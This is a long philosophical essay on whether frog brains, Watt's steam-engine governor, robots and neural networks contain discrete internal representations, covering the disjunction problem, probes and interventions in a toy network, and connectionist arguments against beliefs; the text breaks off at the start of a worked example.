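# Whether minds and neural networks contain discrete, coherent representations

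## What counts as a representation

A representation is something that stands for something else. A street map stands for a city, the word "cat" stands for cats, and most cognitive scientists think that certain brain states stand for places, objects, facts and goals. Philosophers call this property intentionality, a technical term with no special connection to intending. *Intentionality*, by Dennett and Haugeland, defines it as aboutness, which a belief about icebergs has and an iceberg does not.

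Researchers who study artificial neural networks also use the word "representation", but usually in a weaker sense. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) report that engineers use it for any internal encoding of data that a model can use to perform some operation. By that definition, nearly every intermediate step inside a network is a representation. The philosopher William Ramsey, quoted by Yetman (2025) in *Representation in large language models*, complains that the theory has been reduced to the claim that something was causally relevant to the processing, which nobody would deny.

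The question is worth asking under a stricter definition, in which a representation is an internal state that stands for something and that the system uses as standing for it. Brains and neural networks may contain separate states of this kind, which a researcher could find, read and change one at a time. Or talk of representations may be a convenient way to describe something less separable.

### The frog's fly detector

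Much of the philosophical argument has been about the frog. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) recorded the electrical discharges of single fibres in living frogs' optic nerves. Earlier physiologists had worked with small spots of light, and the common assumption was that the eye sends the brain a kind of copy of the light that falls on it. Lettvin's team tried a wider range of stimuli, including things a frog would eat, things it would flee from, and geometrical figures. They used a magnet to move objects over the inside of a grey aluminium hemisphere, 14 inches across, placed in front of the eye.

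The fibres fell into four main groups. One responds to sharp edges, another to moving edges and a third to dimming. A fibre in the fourth group, which the team named net convexity detectors, discharges when a small dark object, 3 degrees across or less, enters the patch of the visual field that it covers, and it keeps discharging if the object stops there. It does not respond to changes in the general lighting or to a straight edge. When the team moved a dark square of 8 degrees through a 7-degree field, the fibre responded well if a corner was in front but not at all if a side was. Objects lighter than the background produce almost no response unless they cast a slight shadow.

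One test used a large colour photograph of flowers and grass, taken from a frog's-eye view. Waving the photograph in front of the eye produced no response. The fibre responded strongly when the experimenters used the magnet to move a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved the two together. Lettvin and his co-authors said they were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers".

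If the fibre's discharge is a representation, the discharge is the vehicle, meaning the physical state that does the representing, and the content is what it stands for, perhaps a fly. The two are easy to tell apart in this case because the discharge is inside the frog's head and the fly is outside it, but people who work on neural networks often blur them. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a philosopher's introduction for AI researchers, collects examples from two well-known papers on the inner workings of networks. In both, "feature" sometimes means a part of the network, such as a curve detector, and sometimes a property of the image, such as a curve. The question "Which features does this network have?" can therefore be about what the network represents or about which of its parts do the representing, and the two call for different methods.

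### Carrying information and being used

The recordings establish that the fibre's discharge carries information about small dark moving things. Information here has a precise meaning, mutual information. Write H(X) for the entropy of a variable X, which is the average surprise in finding out its value, and H(X|Y) for the surprise that remains once one knows Y. The information that Y carries about X is the difference:

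I(X,Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Smoke carries information about fire because someone who sees smoke is less surprised to find a fire. If two variables are independent, observing one does not change how surprising the other is.

It takes little to carry information in this sense. The relation is also symmetrical, so the fire carries exactly as much information about the smoke as the smoke does about the fire, but nobody thinks the fire represents the smoke. The fly detector also carries information that it would be odd to call its content. A tenth of a second of general darkness stops its discharge for good, so a continuing discharge carries the information that the lights have stayed on since the object arrived. Frogs may have some use for that fact, but the recordings give no evidence that they do.

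Yetman therefore proposes a stricter account, on which an internal state R of a system S represents a property z if R carries information about z, S can exploit that information, doing so enables S to behave robustly with regard to z, and R plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. He offers these conditions as jointly sufficient without insisting that each is necessary. His example is a map of Toronto. A walker exploits the map's information about the streets by using it to decide where to turn. If she could only use the map to mop up spilled milk, it would still carry that information, but she would not be exploiting it. The map also carries information about which ink the printer had in stock, but it does not represent the ink for her because nothing she does depends on the ink.

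By this standard, the evidence that the frog's signal is a representation is suggestive but incomplete. Lettvin and colleagues recorded what the fibres carry while each frog lay stretched out on a cork platform under a moist cloth, a position in which a frog does not try to move, so no frog in the experiment acted on the signal. They also remarked that a free frog will starve among motionless food but will leap at any object the size of an insect or worm that moves like one. This behaviour fits the idea that the frog uses the signal, and most philosophers take that use for granted. Strictly speaking, though, it is only a match between two sets of observations. To show use, an experimenter would have to change the fibres' discharge and see whether the frog's leap changes.

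Many philosophers think a representation must be capable of error, but none of Yetman's four conditions mentions this. There was no fly on the aluminium hemisphere, only an object on a magnet, but the fibre still discharged. If the discharge stands for a fly, it misrepresented what was there. Smoke from a stage machine may mislead the audience, but it does not misrepresent anything.

### Flies, or small dark moving things?

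But the same event can be described without any error in it. If the discharge stands for a small dark moving thing, it was correct, because there was one on the hemisphere. It was also correct if it stands for "a fly or a thing on a magnet". The philosopher Jerry Fodor named this the disjunction problem, after the "or". In Landau and Keren's version of his argument, a horse in bad light triggers the state that dogs usually trigger, and the question is what makes that state stand for dogs rather than for dogs-or-horses-in-bad-light. Correlation can't settle this, because the state correlates with the whole disjunction. It also can't settle which point on the causal chain the discharge stands for, because the fly, the light bouncing off it and the image on the retina all precede the discharge and correlate with it.

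Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what goes on inside neural networks, also face this problem. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a published dialogue, describes a network whose internal state for horses sometimes becomes active when the network is shown a picture of a cow at night. A researcher who looks for a state that is active if and only if a horse is present will not find one. She may conclude that the state has several unrelated meanings, when in fact it has one and the network made a mistake.

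Some accounts of representation appeal to function. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helps explain why animals with hearts survived and reproduced, so pumping is the heart's function, and a heart that stops is malfunctioning. Ruth Millikan applies the same reasoning to representations, arguing that a state's content comes from what states of that kind did for the creature's ancestors when things went well. Suppose a frog's detecting cells fire at a small, dark object moved by a magnet, and the frog snaps at it. Snapping benefited ancestral frogs when they caught food, so on Millikan's view the firing represents frog food, roughly a fly, and in this case it is mistaken. Karen Neander also ties content to function, but she looks at what evolution selected the detecting cells to respond to, which is something small, dark and moving. On her view the firing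 was accurate, and things went wrong only when the frog snapped.

The best-known objection to all such theories is Donald Davidson's Swampman. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a living man. The duplicate talks and behaves as the man would, but it has no ancestors and no history of selection, so on a strict reading of these theories its states are about nothing. Landau and Keren report Nicholas Shea's reply that a newly made Swampman would have no settled contents but would soon acquire them by learning from feedback which responses succeed. Functions can come from learning and design as well as from evolution.

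With that amendment, Swampman looks like a small problem for artificial networks, which have a history of training, but the disagreement between Millikan and Neander is a larger one. In the ponds where frogs evolved, nearly all the small dark moving things were edible, so a history in which the cell was selected for finding flies is also a history in which it was selected for finding small dark moving things. The same ambiguity will arise wherever two properties occurred together in a network's training data. A reader commenting under the dialogue proposes dropping history altogether and counting the frog or the network as wrong if it goes on to expect a fly and that expectation fails. This helps with systems that make rich predictions, but it is less clear that a frog makes any.

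The other family of answers appeals to structural resemblance. A map represents a city because the relations among its marks mirror the relations among the streets, and on this theory brains represent things in the same way. In frogs, for example, the optic fibres are thoroughly scrambled inside the nerve, but Lettvin and colleagues found that they end in orderly sheets in a part of the brain called the tectum, with neighbouring points of each sheet corresponding to neighbouring points of the retina. Activity at a point in a sheet can stand for a place in view because of its position relative to the other points. A representation is in error when its structure doesn't match the world, so this account can explain error without appealing to the animal's ancestors.

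The main objection is that resemblance is far too common. Any arrangement of parts mirrors many others, most of them irrelevant. Resemblance also runs in both directions, yet a city does not represent its map. Landau and Keren raise a version of this objection against the claim that large AI models are converging on a shared picture of reality. The evidence for that claim is that different models treat the same pairs of inputs as similar, which they argue does not establish what a given state stands for. Defenders usually answer that only resemblances the system exploits should count. This seems right, but it means that what a state represents depends largely on how the system uses it. In the frog's case, the orderly sheet specifies where the thing is but not whether it is a fly.

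### Explicit and tacit representation

The debate about the frog concerns a nerve fibre whose firing can be recorded, but much of what a system "knows" may not correspond to any such item. Daniel Dennett's paper "Styles of Mental Representation" (1983) is the standard treatment of this problem. According to Segall's *Knowing-How* (2003), Dennett counts something as explicitly represented only if there is a token of it in a functionally relevant place in the system, an interpretation that gives the token its meaning, and a mechanism that reads it. Whatever follows logically from explicit representations is implicit, as Euclid's theorems are in his axioms.

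Dennett's example of tacit representation is a pocket calculator, which Spitzer (2016) works through in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*. A calculator that gives 4 for 2 + 2 has explicit states for the question, the answer and some interim results. But it doesn't store the rule that 2 + 2 = 4, or any other rule of arithmetic, and look it up. Its engineers knew the rules and wired the circuits to conform to them. A different calculator might work from a stored table of sums, and a user might never discover the difference by pressing the keys. The table's entries would be explicit representations, because the machine would look them up.

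Is the tacit kind really representation? A falling stone conforms to the law of gravity and represents nothing. Spitzer replies that the circuitry, unlike the stone, has the function of doing arithmetic, and that it carries information about how arithmetic goes. This is partly a dispute about a word. What matters for anyone who wants to look inside a system is that tacit information has no separate state that encodes it, and so there may be nothing to find, read or edit. (Many writers, Fodor among them, use "tacit knowledge" more broadly, for knowledge a person cannot put into words. That can include rules that the brain stores explicitly.)

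Dennett also argues that some tacit representation is unavoidable. His argument descends from Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949), which attacks the idea that every intelligent act follows from first consulting a rule or plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* explains that following instructions itself takes skill and practice and can go wrong, so using it to explain intelligent action only moves the problem back a step. If applying a rule intelligently required a further rule about how to apply it, the series would never end and nobody would ever act. Some process must therefore run without consulting a rule.

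Fodor and Dennett, who wanted to keep internal rules and representations, both granted this. They responded by making the inner workers less intelligent at each level, down to machinery that operates without consulting rules or representations. As Dennett put it, "we want our storers and manipulators to be stupider than our understander".

Lewis Smith, a researcher in Google DeepMind's interpretability team, applies the regress to neural networks in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*. If a model is supposed to understand a concept by switching on an internal item for it, he asks, how does the item understand the concept? In a later review of his own essay, he calls this objection probably fatal to the view that a network's workings consist of such items, each with one meaning. The objection defeats the view that explicit representations explain everything, but it is compatible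 with a more modest view, on which a network has many explicit representations and the machinery that reads them works tacitly. The frog may well work this way. Its fibre signals the small dark moving thing, and the frog can leap at it without encoding the proposition that small dark moving things are good to eat.

### Three positions

Representationalists hold that cognition works through real internal representations. Fodor, the most committed of them, observed that people constantly predict one another by attributing beliefs and desires, and that this works remarkably well. He argued that the natural explanation is that beliefs and desires are real brain states that cause behaviour in roughly the way everyone supposes. Yetman borrows an example from Shea to make a similar case for simpler representations. A squirrel reaches a bird feeder from many starting points and past many obstacles.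 If it represents the feeder and the space around it, one explanation covers all the routes, whereas we would need a separate explanation for each route if we described only muscles and neurons.

Eliminativists hold that the representations or beliefs in question do not exist. They grant that positing them yields successful predictions, but they don't think this shows that they exist, since many false theories have predicted well. They regard everyday psychology as a theory that includes assumptions about how the brain is organised. One of these is propositional modularity, the assumption that beliefs are separate enough for one to have effects or disappear without the others. If the best science of the brain finds nothing of the kind, eliminativists conclude that there are no beliefs, even if people go on using the word.

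Instrumentalists think both sides misunderstand the purpose of attributing beliefs or representations. In their view, an attribution is a way of describing a system, and good predictions are enough to justify it, whether or not a separate inner item corresponds to it. Dennett is the usual example, although he came to regret the label. In *Dennett's Ark*, a review in the London Review of Books, the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird explains that when we take Dennett's intentional stance, we treat an organism, or even a thermostat, as rational and as having beliefs relevant to its goals, because no other way of looking at it would predict its behaviour so well.

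A person can take different positions on different cases. For example, they can hold that fly detectors are representations and that beliefs don't exist, and the evidence may well support that combination.

### Reading and changing a network with two units

Finding out whether a frog uses a signal takes surgery, but a researcher can read and overwrite every internal state of an artificial network. A toy network that acts as an artificial frog illustrates these methods. Its middle layer has two units, and both respond to whether a fly is in view and whether the light is on. With no fly and the light off, unit 1 has activity 0 and unit 2 has activity 1. A fly adds 1 to each unit, while light adds 1 to unit 1 and subtracts 1 from unit 2. The network snaps its jaws when the sum of the two activities is greater than 2.

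| Scene | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Sum | Unit 1 minus unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark, no fly | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Dark, fly | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Light, no fly | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Light, fly | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Each row gives a pair of activities, which we can plot as a point on a graph. The graph shows the layer's activation space, which has one axis per unit, so a real layer may have thousands of axes. The arrival of a fly always moves the point by (1, 1), one step right and one step up, and switching on the light always moves it by (1, −1), one step right and one step down. Neither of these directions lies along the axis of a single unit, and you can't tell from either unit alone whether there is a fly. Unit 1, for example, has activity 1 both for a fly in the dark and for an empty lit scene. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks encode properties as directions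 in this way.

A probe is a small model that a researcher trains to read a property off the activations. Suppose she trains one to detect the light. It will learn to subtract unit 2 from unit 1 and answer "on" when the result is positive, and the last column shows that it will be right every time. If the light is on in half the scenes and flies come and go independently of it, the layer carries one full bit of information about the light, the most there is to carry. (Unit 1 alone carries half a bit.)

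The probe detects light perfectly, but the network doesn't use that information. An intervention, which is a deliberate change to the internal state, shows this. Adding the light direction, (1, −1), to the dark, empty scene at (0, 1) moves the point to (1, 0). The probe flips from "off" to "on", but the sum stays at 1, so the jaws stay shut. No change along that direction can open them, because it takes from one unit whatever it adds to the other. Adding the fly direction, (1, 1), to the same starting point moves it to (1, 2). The sum rises to 3 and the network snaps, even though there is no fly.

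The disjunction problem is also a second weakness of probes. Suppose a researcher trains a fly probe on only two kinds of scene, empty ones in the dark and ones with flies in the light. Unit 2 has activity 1 in both, so the probe can rely only on unit 1, and the natural dividing line is at 1, midway between 0 and 2. The two kinds of scene left out of training, flies in the dark and empty scenes in the light, both fall exactly on that line, so the training gives no reason to interpret the probe as detecting "fly" rather than "light".

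Interventions are better evidence, but they can put a network into a state it never enters by itself. For example, adding the fly direction when a fly is already present in the dark gives (2, 3), a point that no scene produces. The toy network handles this point without trouble, but a large network in such a state may behave in ways that reveal little about how it normally works. A change in behaviour is also not enough, because random damage to a layer changes behaviour too. Yetman asks that the behaviour change in a way that makes sense given the supposed content.

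### Five questions

The same five questions apply to any state proposed as a representation, whether in a frog or a language model, although researchers study the two in very different ways.

1. Does the state carry the information? Recordings and probes can answer this, and a good answer is only a beginning.
2. Does the system use it? Here one needs an intervention, and behaviour that shifts to suit the supposed content.
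3. Can it be wrong? There has to be some standard, from evolution, training or the system's own predictions, by which the state can misfire.
4. Can it be changed separately? This is separability, and it comes in degrees. In the toy network the light and fly directions are at right angles, so an edit to one leaves the other alone. If light had moved the point by (1, 0) instead, the same edit would have pushed the sum from 1 to 2, to the very brink of a snap. The frog looks promising on this score. Its four main groups of fibres end in four separate layers of the tectum, and when Lettvin and colleagues cut the nerve and let it grow back, the fibres sorted themselves into their old layers without mixing.
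5. Does it have one definite content and one correct decomposition? The frog shows how hard the part about content is. The part about decomposition arises even with two units. One can describe the toy layer as a fly direction and a light direction, or unit by unit, with unit 1 as a count of how many of the two things are present. Both descriptions reproduce every number in the table. The jaws depend only on the sum, which is a reason to treat the fly direction as real. They give no reason at all to pick out the light direction from the many others that would complete the description.

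## The steam-engine governor: control that may need no representation

In "What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?" (1995), the philosopher Tim van Gelder challenged the idea that an animal or a machine must contain a representation of something to cope well with it. His example is the centrifugal governor, a device that James Watt fitted to steam engines to steady their speed. Van Gelder used it to argue that a job that seems to require measuring and calculating can be done without either, and that cognition may work the same way.

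### Two ways to steady an engine

Suppose a steam engine drives several looms. Attaching another loom increases the engine's workload and would slow the looms already running (Weinberger, 2025, *Homeostasis and Causal Control*). Something therefore has to let in more steam when the engine slows down and less when it speeds up.

Van Gelder first imagines a governor that controls the engine's speed step by step. It measures the speed of the flywheel and compares it with the desired speed. If the two match, it measures again. If they differ, it measures the steam pressure, calculates how much the pressure should change, calculates how far to move the valve, moves it, then starts again. This device contains explicit representations, because one part has to produce a value for the speed that another part reads. Van Gelder thinks that representation, calculation, a fixed order of steps and a division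 into specialised parts tend to occur together.

Watt's governor has a vertical spindle that turns at a rate proportional to the engine's speed. Two arms with metal balls at their ends are hinged to the spindle and swing outwards and upwards as it turns faster. A linkage joins the arms to the steam valve, so that rising arms close the valve and falling arms open it. While the arms are still moving, the valve is moving too, and the altered flow of steam is already changing the engine's speed. Because these changes happen together, the process does not divide into a measuring step followed by a calculating step.

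### The equation for the arms

Let θ be the angle between an arm and the spindle, so that θ is 0 when the arm hangs straight down. The engine's speed is ω, and n is a constant that depends on the gearing, which makes nω the speed of the spindle. The arm has length l, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and r measures the friction. With θ′ for the rate at which the angle changes and θ″ for the rate at which θ′ changes, the equation is:

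θ″ = (nω)² cosθ sinθ − (g/l) sinθ − rθ′

The first term is the outward effect of the spinning. It grows with the square of the spindle's speed and with the ball's distance from the spindle, which gives the factor sinθ. The factor cosθ appears because only part of the outward force points along the arc on which the ball can move. The second term is gravity, which pulls the ball back down the same arc. The third is friction, which opposes any movement and keeps the arms from swinging for ever.

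When the arms are at rest, θ′ and θ″ are both 0. The friction term disappears, and the first two terms must be equal:

(nω)² cosθ sinθ = (g/l) sinθ

Dividing both sides by (nω)² sinθ, which is not 0 once the arms have lifted, gives the resting angle:

cosθ = g/(l n²ω²)

Suppose the arms are half a metre long and g = 9.81 m/s². If the spindle turns at 6 radians per second, a little under one turn a second, cosθ is 9.81/18, or 0.545, and the arms rest at about 57°. At 7 radians per second, cosθ is 9.81/24.5, or 0.400, and the angle is about 66°. Every speed above roughly 4.4 radians per second has its own resting angle. At lower speeds the arms hang straight down, so the angle carries no information about which low speed the engine is running at.

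### Bechtel's reply

These numbers seem to make the arm angle a good candidate for a representation. Anyone who saw the arms resting at 57° could work out that the spindle was turning at 6 radians per second. In *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, the philosopher William Bechtel argues that the angle does stand for the speed. On his account, a representation needs something it represents and a user that acts on the information it carries. Here the angle carries information about the flywheel's speed, and the valve uses that information. The flywheel's speed can't move a valve directly, so Watt added the arms to turn the speed into a form the valve could use.

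One can easily check that the valve uses the angle. If someone lifted the arms by hand while the spindle was turning at 6 radians per second, the valve would partly close and the engine would slow down, as it should if it had been running too fast. The recordings from the frog's optic nerve included no such test.

Van Gelder anticipated the suggestion that the angle of the governor's arms represents the engine's speed, and he objected that standard explanations of the governor "never talk about representations". Bechtel answers that the word doesn't matter. Van Gelder himself explains that the arms rise when the engine speeds up, which closes the valve, and Bechtel thinks this explanation already treats the angle as standing in for the speed.

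Neither side clearly wins this exchange. The equations for the arms and the engine together account for everything the governor does without mentioning representation. Salay (2021) similarly argues in *How Reductive Analyses Are Confused and How to Fix Them* that calling a thermostat's metal strip a representation of temperature predicts nothing that the chain of causes doesn't. But Bechtel's description explains why the governor has arms at all, which the equations do not.

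A representational description can also be useful to people who don't take it literally. *Predictions in the eye of the beholder* (Baltieri, 2020) models the governor using active inference, a framework that describes systems as if they made and corrected predictions. The paper defends the framework as a mathematical modelling tool. This instrumentalist position is perhaps easiest to hold about the governor, because nobody thinks the device has beliefs.

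### When the engine changes speed

Van Gelder's more serious objections concern the arms while they are moving. The formula for the resting angle doesn't apply then, because the spindle's speed determines only how the arms accelerate. Suppose the spindle jumps from 6 to 7 radians per second. The arms are still at 57° but start accelerating outward at about 5.9 radians per second squared. With light friction, they will swing past 66° before settling there. With no friction, and the spindle held at 7 radians per second, they would swing out to about 75° and back, and the valve would respond to every angle along the way even though the spindle's speed stayed the same. Van Gelder concludes that saying the angle correlates with the speed is grossly inadequate.

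Bechtel accepts that the governor's arms lag behind the engine, and says that during the lag they partly misrepresent its speed. He relies on Millikan's view that a state can represent something without ever correlating with it. On this view, a detector designed to signal radiation leaks would represent leaks even if none had ever occurred and all its alarms had been false.

This reply is partly right. Any signal takes time to produce, so if lag ruled out representation, the frog would have no representations either. Treating the lag as error can also help explain why the engine's speed swings up and down when a governor moves its valve too strongly. A natural explanation is that the valve keeps responding to a speed the engine no longer has. But the angle counts as wrong only because of Watt's purpose in building the device. No part of the governor compares the angle with the true speed,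 so nothing in it could detect the error.

Van Gelder's "deepest" reason is that angle and speed continuously determine each other, which he thinks makes representation "just the wrong sort of conceptual tool to apply". This goes too far. A speedometer reading stands for a car's speed even though the driver keeps changing the speed in response to it. Bechtel makes the same point in general terms, and he quotes van Gelder himself, writing with Robert Port, as granting that dynamical models "allow plenty of room for representation". (A dynamical model describes a system by equations for how its quantities change over time, as the equation above does.)

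The mutual influence does create a different problem, which is working out what the angle stands for. Weinberger shows that the governor can't hold the engine at a constant speed, although van Gelder and most other writers describe it as doing so. The engine's speed determines the angle at which the arms settle, and that angle sets the valve, so the engine can get a different steady supply of steam only by running at a different speed. For example, if a heavy workload needs the valve opening that goes with 57°, the spindle must settle at 6 radians per second, and if a lighter one needs the opening that goes with 66°, it must settle at 7. The speed usually varies less than this. When the engine is running steadily, the turning force from the steam equals the opposing force from the workload, and each workload has its own angle.

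So a steady angle corresponds to the workload as exactly as it corresponds to the speed. Watt's purpose is a reason to say the angle represents speed. Weinberger argues that what the governor really achieves is matching the steam supply to the workload, which would be a reason to say the angle represents workload instead. This is the disjunction problem again, and more observations of the steady engine won't solve it, because the governor itself keeps speed and workload correlated.

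### Brooks's robots

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, defended an engineering version of van Gelder's claim in "Intelligence without Representation" (1991). Mobile robots usually built a model of their surroundings, planned a route through it and then followed the plan. Brooks instead built robots from layers that each connected sensors to motors independently. In one robot, the lowest layer steered it away from nearby obstacles, another made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. Another robot, Herbert, roamed the laboratory's offices collecting empty drink cans. None of the robots had a central model of the world, so they used their sensors again each time they had to locate an obstacle.

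The robots are better evidence than the governor in one respect, since finding a way around a cluttered office is much closer to what animals do. However, the argument about definitions applies here too. Brooks acknowledged that his robots passed numbers from one process to another, but he declined to call these numbers representations. By Bechtel's standard, a number represents the distance to a wall if it tracks that distance and the motors use it to turn away from the wall. Brooks showed that a robot can do quite a lot without a central map or plan. This is a substantial result about explicit models, but it leaves open whether simpler states inside the robots represent anything.

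### Tasks that concern what is absent

The governor and the robots have easier jobs because they can sense what they respond to. The engine's speed acts on the arms the whole time, and an obstacle reflects a signal whenever the robot checks for it. The philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio argued in 1994 that other tasks are "representation-hungry". Some of these concern absent things, such as next week's journey or what would have happened if one had taken the other road. Others concern things that are present but share no physical property that a sensor could respond to. Stolen goods, for example, need not look or sound different from other goods. Clark and Toribio argued that in both kinds of task, something inside the system has to stand in for what the senses can't supply.

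Watt's governor can't prepare for a loom that someone will attach in ten minutes. A robot with no record of where it has seen cans can't set off for one it passed yesterday in another room.

Salay replies that dynamical models without representations have had some success even with mental imagery, which looks like a clear case of thinking about something absent. She objects only to the assumption that the representations people use to plan and draw inferences must be inside the head. Her reply weakens the claim that such tasks are impossible without inner representations. But if a system acts now on something it encountered yesterday, and has left no record of it in the world, some internal state must have lasted in between and must affect what the system does. That state is at least a strong candidate for a representation, whatever mathematics describes it, though it might be mixed in with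 everything else the system has stored.

### Failures of rational action

A different argument for representation starts from mistakes. In *Representationalism and Rationality*, Bielecka and Miłkowski describe a student, Alice, who waits at a bus stop with no timetable for a direct bus that usually comes at 9:05. The bus company cancelled the service the day before. Waiting won't achieve her goal, but she isn't irrational. They explain her choice by attributing to her a false belief about the bus. They give a similar example of a dog that searches the garden for a bone its owner has already taken away.

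They argue that a rational agent that represents its situation well enough chooses means that are likely to work. Alice is rational but has chosen means that are not likely to work, so they conclude that she does not represent her situation well enough.

The argument is valid, but it doesn't quite establish misrepresentation, because a creature with no representations also fails to represent its situation well enough. An opponent could say that Alice waits out of habit, because waiting at that stop has worked before. Bielecka and Miłkowski think such opponents must explain how agents can be rational without representations. If Alice read a notice about the cancellation, she would leave at once, although nothing about waiting had yet gone wrong. This is easy to explain if the notice changed a belief, but hard to explain by habit alone.

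The governor gives no such reason to posit a false belief. If the belt that turns its spindle snaps, the arms drop, the valve opens wide and the engine races. The fallen arms and the linkage explain the accident completely, so we don't need to say that the arms misrepresent the engine as having stopped, and nobody needs to defend the governor's rationality. Bielecka and Miłkowski themselves exempt simple tracking, such as a bacterium's movement along a chemical gradient, and they accept that some systems adapt through feedback without being sensitive to what their models represent.

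### How demanding a definition?

The arm angle easily meets Yetman's conditions for representation, since it carries information about the engine's speed and the engine stays steady because the valve exploits that information. It does not meet the stricter conditions in Lee and Calder (2023), *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)*. Lee and Calder require a structural resemblance that the system exploits to guide action, and they also require that the system can use the representation when its target is absent and can detect when the representation is wrong. The governor's angles do mirror the order of the engine's speeds, and they guide the valve. But the arms can't be used to try out a speed that the engine doesn't have, and the governor can't detect an error in its own angle.

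The angle may still represent something even though it fails this test, because Lee and Calder offer their conditions as sufficient for representation and allow that there may be other kinds. The test may also exclude a frog's fly detector. Bielecka and Miłkowski quote Fodor's remark that Macbeth can recover from mistaking an appearance for a dagger, whereas a frog has no way to tell flies from pellets. If Fodor is right, the frog's fly detector can't detect its errors either.

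How much it matters whether a brain or a network represents something depends on the definition of representation. If the definition is broad enough to include the governor's arms, knowing that a system has representations may reveal little about whether it can plan or notice its own mistakes. Under a narrower definition that excludes them, the governor shows that good control is possible without representation. Under either definition, steady running is poor evidence of how an engine's governor works, because a fast enough step-by-step governor could keep the engine as steady as Watt's.

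## A network that stores sixteen facts in the same weights

A person has many thousands of beliefs, and people often ask which of them led to a particular act. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued that this question may have no answer. They trained a small neural network to store sixteen facts and found no separate state in it for any one of them. They concluded that if human memory works the same way, there are no beliefs.

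### What common sense assumes about beliefs

Their argument depends on propositional modularity, the assumption that beliefs are functionally discrete, have meaning, and cause other beliefs and behaviour. "Functionally discrete" means that a person can gain or lose one belief while the others stay the same. For example, it makes sense to say that Henry woke from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys were in the refrigerator. But Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, points out that someone who forgets he has unplugged the phone also forgets that he has unplugged something, so at best beliefs come and go in small groups.

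The most demanding part of the assumption is that one belief can cause an inference while another belief that would also support it plays no part. Inspector Clouseau hears a butler claim that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau has long believed that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs. He could infer from either belief alone that the butler is lying. According to common sense, he may have used only the belief about the train, and there is usually a fact about which belief he used.

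Older models of memory fit this picture well. In a semantic network, each stored proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts it involves. A researcher can delete one node without changing the others, or check whether a particular search of the memory activated it.

### Sixteen sentences and a seventeenth

Ramsey and colleagues built something different. Their Network A has 16 input units, one output unit, and four "hidden" units in between. Each sentence is a string of ones and zeros, with eight inputs for the subject and eight for what the sentence attributes to it. Ten of the sixteen sentences are true and six are false. These are four of them, along with one that the team used later:

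| Sentence | Subject code | Attribute code | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 11000011 | 00001111 | true |
| Cats have fur | 11001100 | 00001111 | true |
| Fish have scales | 11110000 | 00110000 | true |
| Fish have fleas | 11110000 | 00111111 | false |
| Fish have eggs (added later) | 11110000 | 11001000 | true |

The team trained the network by backpropagation, which repeatedly adjusts the connection weights to reduce the error in the output. They stopped when every true sentence gave an output above 0.9 and every false one gave an output below 0.1. The network also gave the right output for two sentences it had not been trained on, "Cats have legs" (true) and "Cats have scales" (false).

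The trained network has 64 weights leading into the hidden units, four leading out, and five biases, which are constants added to the units' totals. "Dogs have fur" switches on eight inputs, so half of the 64 incoming weights and all four hidden units affect the result. Most of those weights also affect the results for other sentences. For example, the first two inputs are on for every sentence because all three subject codes begin with 11.

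Network B had the same training as network A, plus a seventeenth sentence, "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, one could point to the node added for this fact. When the team compared the two networks, they found many differences scattered through the weights, but none they could identify as the new fact.

This comparison is weaker than it looks because networks normally start training from random weights, and two that start from different weights will usually end up different even if they learn the same sentences. The paper's description leaves open whether A and B had the same starting weights. If they didn't, some of the differences between them may have nothing to do with the extra sentence. A better test would be to teach the finished Network A that sentence and see which weights changed.

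### From the network to the non-existence of beliefs

The argument goes like this:

1. Everyday psychology is a theory, and beliefs are among the things it posits.
2. The theory is committed to propositional modularity.
3. Networks like A and B contain no discrete, meaningful states that play a causal role on some occasions and stay idle on others.
4. So if such networks give the best account of human memory, they contain nothing that we could plausibly identify with a belief.
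5. If the theory that replaces an older one contains nothing we could identify with the older theory's posits, those posits do not exist.

Ramsey and colleagues conclude that if networks of this kind give the best account of human memory, there are no beliefs. They take no position on whether the networks are good models of people, and they note that a reader who is certain that beliefs exist can instead reject the networks as the best account of memory.

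"Networks of this kind" also refers only to networks that meet three conditions. The information must be spread over many weights, single hidden units must have no natural meaning, and researchers must be offering the network as an account of thinking itself rather than of the hardware on which some tidier system runs. The last condition matters because a word processor may scatter the parts of one sentence across a computer's memory, yet someone who knew the addresses could delete only that sentence.

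The fifth premise is about when to conclude that the things a theory posits don't exist, rather than that the theory was wrong about them. Chemists concluded that phlogiston, the substance that burning things were supposed to release, doesn't exist. Astronomers who gave up Ptolemy's system still believed in planets. Ramsey and colleagues admit that they have no general rule for telling such cases apart. Soon afterwards, in *Do True Believers Exist?*, Stich doubted that there is such a rule and suspected that "beliefs do not exist" is neither true nor false.

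Other critics reject the second premise. Egan argues that common sense includes no view about how the inner causes of behaviour are built. She draws an analogy with the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which plays a distinct role in genetics even though the complicated chemical structure that makes it up may play no distinct role in biochemistry. The philosopher Andy Clark goes further and denies that common sense requires treating beliefs as straightforward causes at all. Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, replies that philosophers, himself included, have been making claims about what ordinary people think without doing the experiments needed to find out.

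The third premise is about networks. Egan also objects to this one, saying that a representation can be spread over many weights and still cause things. That is true, but it doesn't resolve the Clouseau case. If his beliefs about the hotel and the train are both spread over the same weights, the weights as a whole may cause his conclusion without there being any fact about which belief did.

### Two facts in two weights

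The third premise is easier to assess in a network small enough to work out by hand. Take one output unit with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two weights, w₁ and w₂:

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

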